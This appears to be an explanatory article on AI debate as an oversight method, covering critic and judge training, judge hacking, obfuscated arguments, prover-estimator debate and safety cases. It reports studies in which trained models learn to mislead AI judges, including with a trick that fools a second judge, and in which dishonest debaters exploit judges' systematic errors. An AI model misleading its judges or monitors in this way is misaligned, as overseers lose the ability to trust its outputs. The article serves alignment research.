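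A solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose the solver is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The critic then learns to attack every answer, and the judge's acceptance rates fall to 30% and 10%. The share of correct verdicts drops from 79% to 36%, mainly because the judge now rejects most right answers. But the reliability ratio (the first acceptance rate divided by the second) rises from 2.7 to 3, and a right answer is still the solver's best chance of reward. The solver's accuracy suffers only when the critic wins so consistently that being right no longer helps, as in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits.

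Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments partly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of their problems, so to leave room for improvement, they restricted how much it could reason. Their judge was already highly accurate too. On Kenton and colleagues' harder problems, a stronger model still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticising.

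Easy problems also give a critic more incentive to mislead the judge. If the solver is right 95% of the time, the critic can win at most 5% of debates by pointing out real errors, and can win the rest only by misleading the judge. If the solver is right 65% of the time, the critic can win up to 35% honestly. The incentive to mislead should also grow on hard problems as the solver improves.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also dominated when it could write as much as it liked. The two experiments differed in their models, problems and training methods as well as their limits on the critic, and nobody has varied the difficulty alone.

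### Does the critic need to train at all?

Debate training takes a lot of compute, partly because the critic is trained too. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment investigated whether the critic needs training, using a method that takes less compute. Instead of training models, they generated many attempts and selected those that did best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model, acting as the judge, scored every solution-critique pair.

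They could then calculate the effect of stronger or weaker selection without generating anything new. If a pool contains N solutions, the chance that the best of n random draws is the solution ranked r from the bottom is

P(selected) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected from one draw, 18% from ten and 33% from twenty. If the favourite is a convincing error, drawing more solutions makes that error more common, as training would. The researchers selected critiques in the same way, favouring those that lowered the solver's score most.

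Selecting solutions without a critic lowered accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs, but raised it by about 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the coloured-grid puzzles. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. Letting the solver reply helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where giving the solver more room to think worked better.

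So the benefit came from having a critic, not from making the critic stronger. Kenton and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their preliminary experiments, debate did no better than training without a critic when the critic did not learn or when the debate allowed draws.

Both results could be correct. A critic that never changes is in effect part of the judge, and a solver that trains for long enough can learn to beat the two together. Selecting the best of 20 attempts at one question does not let a solver discover a trick that works on every question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this difference and adds that its main results cover only 28 questions and are too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic. Its debaters also could not reason privately, so critics sometimes raised several imaginary faults before finding a real one, which may have made the judge distrust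 them.

### Would a better judge be enough?

Even if judges' errors cause the trouble, Kenton and colleagues doubt that improving the judge would be enough without adding an opponent. They hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

Experiments with AI judges show how large those flaws can be. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a small model on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts as the reward and preventing it from writing out its reasoning. The share of its own answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. In one run, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%, while the share of right answers it accepted stayed at about 96%. The reliability ratio, which is the acceptance rate for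 right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones, therefore fell from about 1.5 to 1.1.

A panel of judges offered little protection. Even when models from three developers all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou argues that each judge was assessing how plausible an answer looked, so an answer that fooled one tended to fool the others. Any other panel whose members all respond to plausibility would have the same problem.

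Making the judge work out its own answer first did help. When Zhou only asked it to recompute the solution while checking it, it accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to an answer of its own before comparing, it accepted about 1%. If a judge really works independently and accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

P(accepted | wrong) ≤ 1 − P(judge solves the problem)

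where the last term covers only problems that the model got wrong. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of those, which put the limit at 7%. But this judge needed little help. A judge who can't solve a problem gets no protection from the formula, and would also reject right answers that it couldn't reach itself. Debate is meant for that judge.

How much a model can exploit the judge also depends on how often the model is wrong, because the judge's approval rate can exceed the model's accuracy by no more than the share of its answers that are wrong. Harder tasks give the model more to learn, but they also give it more wrong answers to pass off as right. When Zhou let the model reason in writing, it was right 84% of the time before training, and after training the judge's approval rate exceeded its accuracy by only about 9 percentage points. Without written reasoning, the gap after training was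 74 points.

Judges that reason before they decide do better in some respects. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large model as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Models trained with non-reasoning judges soon learned to exploit them, so their scores from the small judge rose while those from the large one fell. Models trained with reasoning judges scored well with both. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that these models had learned to mislead the large judge too, using a method that also worked on another model from the same developer. So a second judge's approval is poor evidence that the first was not fooled.

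It is less clear whether exploitation depends on how good the judge is or on how much better it is than the model it judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared 12 combinations of small models and judges on school mathematics. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69). But late in training, even the best judge accepted about half of all wrong answers.

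The size of the gap between judge and model did not predict how quickly exploitation began. A 0.5-billion-parameter model began exploiting a 3-billion-parameter judge after roughly 26 training steps, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model took roughly 90 steps with a 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the first pair had the wider gap. Wang tested only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to formally separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own ability.

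All but one of Wang's judges were also at least as large as the model in training, whereas developers worry most about weaker judges. Kenton and colleagues did test weaker judges, but weakening a judge both lowered its ability and widened the gap, so their experiment can't separate the two either.

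## Can a false argument hide its flaw from every critic?

The critics in these training experiments could often find a solver's mistakes, though the judge didn't always believe them. But some false arguments may contain mistakes that no critic can find. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that people defending false answers could often construct such arguments.

The researchers ran debates between people on physics questions about things such as icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and changed the rules whenever they found a way for a dishonest debater to cheat. To stop debaters from evading questions, they made each side state explicit claims and continued the debate on one of them. A dishonest debater can also say something ambiguous and choose its meaning later. For AI debaters, the researchers' remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes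 a statement and let the opponent question that copy, without telling the copy which part of the argument is now in dispute.

Debaters could also gain by overstating their confidence. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever came closer to the actual answer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored probabilities with a rule that penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that honest estimates score higher on average.

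They had no remedy for the obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many plausible steps that no participant can find the faulty one. An expert opponent may be certain that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say where the mistake is.

### One bad step in a thousand

A debater can build such an argument by picking a claim that would support the false answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about an even chance of being true. The debater asserts the claim, argues that the answer follows from it, and then does the same with more claims. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand. But the debater doesn't know which ones are false either, so cross-examining the debater can't reveal them.

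Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. An honest debater can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, without finding its factors. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime by claiming that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But the dishonest debater can keep splitting the range in the same way, and anyone who could reliably identify a false claim each time could factor the number.

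They doubt that this particular argument would cause trouble, because the honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is hard and the test is easy to check. In the physics debates, they saw no comparable difference between the honest and obfuscated arguments.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random will miss the error 99% of the time. A sound argument always passes the same check, so the judge's reliability ratio is only about 1.01. Random checks work much better if a false argument must contain many wrong steps.

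| Wrong steps among 1,000 | Chance that ten random checks find one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 200 | 89% |

The judge can't side with an opponent merely for insisting that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano mapped parts of two honest arguments, and one had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on the final claims. If 30 independent claims are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 74%. At 96% each, the chance is 29%. Few judges can tell 96% from 99%, so few could tell the stronger argument from the weaker one.

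Experts face this problem because they often know an answer for reasons they can't easily explain. A physicist may see at once how an object will move, from years of experience with similar problems. To convince a layperson, the physicist must build a much longer argument from simpler ideas, and may not be able to spot an error in such an argument. An AI system that has learned its own concepts from data could be in the same position.

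Irving and colleagues' proofs avoid the difficulty by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that without it, people can trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. They also noted that obfuscated arguments may matter less in debates with few rules, where a dishonest debater can be vague or change the subject instead.

### Making the prover find fault with the doubts

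One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument, as in the doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023. For example, a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Writing everything out gives up the main attraction of the ledger debate, in which the debaters examined only the disputed part of a long calculation.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 paper by the same researchers, proposes a procedure that keeps this shortcut. The prover, Alice, defends an answer. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each part of her argument is to be true, without having to find the flaw. Alice has to show where his doubts are misplaced.

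1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice starts with a larger reward if Bob thinks her answer likely.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into a few smaller claims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains if she named the direction of the change correctly and loses if she named the opposite one.
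4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate repeats steps 2 and 3 with that claim.
5. When the claims are small enough, a human judge rules on the last one.

In the last step, before any scaling,

Alice's reward = direction × (ruling − Bob's probability)

where the direction is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right", and the ruling is 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

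Suppose Alice's answer depends on ten claims, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and the other time she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. If all ten claims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 every time. The two arguments may look the same to a judge, but over many debates only the honest one earns Alice a positive average score.

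Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice knows the answers to the smaller claims and her argument is stable, honesty earns her at least a certain average reward, whatever Bob does. They also prove that for any dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to what she deserves for her accuracy, even if neither of them can find the flaws. The second guarantee doesn't require stability, so instability doesn't make the procedure less safe. It does make the procedure less useful, because if the only argument for a true answer is unstable, the procedure rejects it.

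These guarantees hold on average over many questions, not on each one. The second also requires Bob to have more computing power than Alice, and the bound on his extra work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The proof uses the true answers to construct Bob, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to build him, and training would have to find him.

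### Which arguments are stable?

Even if all 1,000 steps of a proof are right, Bob can give each one a 99.9% chance and still insist that the conclusion is false, because one wrong step would be enough. Alice then gains only 0.001 for correcting him on any step. To compensate, the procedure raises the stakes each round, but this works only if small doubts about the parts can't cause a large doubt about the whole. An argument is stable to degree ρ (the Greek letter rho) if

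P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. A July 2026 revision of the paper introduced this definition after new co-authors found that an earlier one had led to an error in the main theorem.

Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and 60 out of 90 do. An opponent has to discredit 15 of those 60 to remove the majority. If a random 15 of the 60 are wrong, each study has a one-in-four chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. When every supporting part counts equally, ρ is the number of supporting parts divided by the number that must fail to change the conclusion.

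The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels of splitting. The last column of the table shows this for three levels of similarly structured claims.

| Argument | Supporting parts | Failures that overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies agree | 60 | 15 | 4 | 64 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
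| Proof with 1,000 necessary steps | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

Repeatedly splitting the proof in half doesn't help. Each split has a ρ of only 2, but it takes ten levels of splitting to reach a single step, and the factors of 2 multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

A newer procedure, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, makes the stability requirement explicit by letting Bob win if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks one of her supporting claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If Alice falsely says that two-thirds of the studies support her, at least a quarter of the studies she cites must not support her, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking one of those. With three such levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of picking a false claim at every level, and 190 debates would give him a 95% chance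 of catching her. If there were 99 studies or claims at each level, checking everything would require looking at about 970,000 items.

This procedure works on every question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, so Bob no longer needs to tailor his strategy to Alice's. But the researchers also proved that no procedure can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Fragile arguments will therefore still take a lot of work to check unless debaters can exploit known structure in how people judge.

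Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments from empirical science and law to be stable, because these arguments combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. They think mathematical proofs are likely to be unstable, and suggest checking proofs with software and using debate for everything else.

Many practical arguments fall between these two kinds. The 60 drug studies may have measured blood pressure rather than deaths, so the argument that the drug saves lives must also assume that lowering blood pressure does. One essential assumption like this does little harm, since it raises ρ only from 4 to 5. A claim that nothing is wrong anywhere is much more fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI programmer that supports its code with many tests, none of them decisive. Tests can provide stable evidence that a program usually works, but the claim that nobody has hidden a malicious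 instruction in it depends on every line. Supervisors of powerful AI systems will often care most about claims that nothing is wrong anywhere.

The 2025 version of the paper suggested making arguments stable by supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote, but the researchers acknowledged that the judge can't verify that the evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post by someone outside the field, tries to formalise the problem. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. If all five rely on the same data and are therefore right or wrong together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single study.

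### Twenty rulings in a row

Judges make mistakes too, and in some debates each ruling depends on the one before. If a judge makes 20 successive rulings, each is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

To get all 20 right 95% of the time, the judge would have to be right about each one 99.7% of the time.

If the errors are independent, a panel can fix this. Three judges who are each right 98% of the time produce a correct majority 99.9% of the time, and the chance of 20 correct rulings rises from 67% to 98%. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 67%. Between these extremes, K judges whose errors have a correlation of c reduce the random variation in the panel's error rate by as much as

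K / (1 + (K − 1)c)

independent judges would. Three judges with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore worth only about 1.15 independent ones.

AI judges seem to be closer to the bad extreme. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether an answer is correct. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the top five models was right 89.61% of the time. The top models shared most of their mistakes. When judges debated each other, they never did better than the strongest judge in the group working alone.

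Courts have tried to make human judges more consistent. Liu and colleagues point to checklists and structured ways of considering several factors, which have reduced differences between judges' decisions. But judges can also agree because they all make the same mistake.

Systematic errors are more dangerous in a debate than in an ordinary survey of opinion because debaters can look for them. Suppose a question could lead to any of 1,000 small claims, and the judge always gets ten of them wrong. If the debate reached a claim at random, the judge would rule wrongly 1% of the time, but a debater who knew the judge's weaknesses and could choose the claim would reach one of those ten every time.

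In prover-estimator debate, Alice chooses which claim to pursue. If she picks a claim the judge wrongly believes, Bob loses by giving the true probability, so he will learn to predict the judge's ruling instead of the truth. Having the judge rule only once, at the end, avoids accumulating errors over 20 rulings but doesn't solve this problem.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, discusses ways to strengthen debate against such errors but offers only a partial remedy. The design choices include when to consult people, how to train them and whether to let debaters raise counterarguments. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) is, according to its subtitle, "a call for solutions".

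### What does a verdict teach the debaters?

Even a judge who makes no mistakes might fail to train good debaters. One researcher raised this objection on an online forum, using an example much like the ledger debate. The judge in the example can add only two numbers at a time. The first debater says the total is 92. The second says it is 91, and that the two halves of the list add up to 50 and 41. The first calls this a lie and gives no figures of its own.

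A judge who simply backs the answer that seems more likely can't confirm either half. If the first debater is usually right, perhaps because it chooses its answer first, the judge should back it again. Breaking the total into parts gains the second debater nothing and exposes it to more objections.

According to this researcher, such a judge gives poor feedback throughout training. Early on, the judge has no reason to trust the subtotals, so debaters have no reason to offer them. Later, the judge trusts the first debater so much that catching it in a lie may not change the verdict, because the lie might have been an irrelevant slip.

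Other rules also have problems. If the judge accepts every claim that nobody refutes, the debater who speaks last has an advantage. If a debater loses by being the first to say something demonstrably false, the safest strategy is to say as little as possible.

A researcher who had worked on the debate experiments replied that if nobody challenges a claim, the judge should assume the debater could have defended it in the time remaining, rather than rely on trust alone. If someone challenges it, the debate moves to that claim, and the judge decides the whole debate on that claim. Under these rules, a debater who gives subtotals beats one who neither gives any nor challenges them, so the second debater in the example would win.

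The person who replied admitted that this assumption is false early in training, when debaters miss obvious errors. It was also an open question how much a judge can infer from knowing that a claim would survive a debate of a certain length. The critic still found the rules incomplete, but thought that hiding which debater had answered first would remove most of the problem, because the judge could no longer favour the debater who usually tells the truth.

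The training runs by Kenton and colleagues suggest that verdicts can be a useful training signal without such elaborate rules, but those debates were short exchanges about a complete solution, while the objection concerns long arguments that debaters have to break into parts. Obfuscated arguments are a particular threat to the proposed rules, which treat the lack of a successful challenge as evidence for a claim. An obfuscated argument can go unchallenged because nobody can find its flaw.

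### What a safety case would still have to establish

Developers who wanted to rely on debate would need a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what debate would need to support such a case: good human input, "exploration guarantees" and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Together these should ensure that training rewards the right behaviour.

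Prover-estimator debate partly solves obfuscation, since it protects against false arguments but can't approve true ones that are unstable. Some researchers admire the mathematics but doubt that it should change anyone's mind much about how serious obfuscation is. Good human input requires either judges who make no systematic errors or a procedure that prevents debaters from exploiting those errors.

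An exploration guarantee is evidence that the debaters have tried enough strategies in training. Without one, both might learn to ignore certain flaws. If exposing a flaw would win the debate, and the debaters find no better strategy when they explore further, they probably aren't ignoring flaws they could expose. Nobody yet knows how to provide such a guarantee for a large AI system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that debaters might hide information in how they split up a claim, since many different splits would be acceptable.

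Rewarding the right behaviour doesn't ensure that a system will keep behaving that way after training. Buhl and colleagues therefore require training to continue while the system is in use, and limit their argument to low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is disastrous. This limit matters because the guarantee for prover-estimator debate still allows some mistakes. If its assumptions hold, the system answers correctly with probability at least 1 − 5ε, where ε is a margin of error that depends on the training. If ε is 0.1%, the system could still make 5,000 mistakes in a million tasks. That may be acceptable if the mistakes are clumsy emails that further training can correct, but not if a single mistake could switch off the training.
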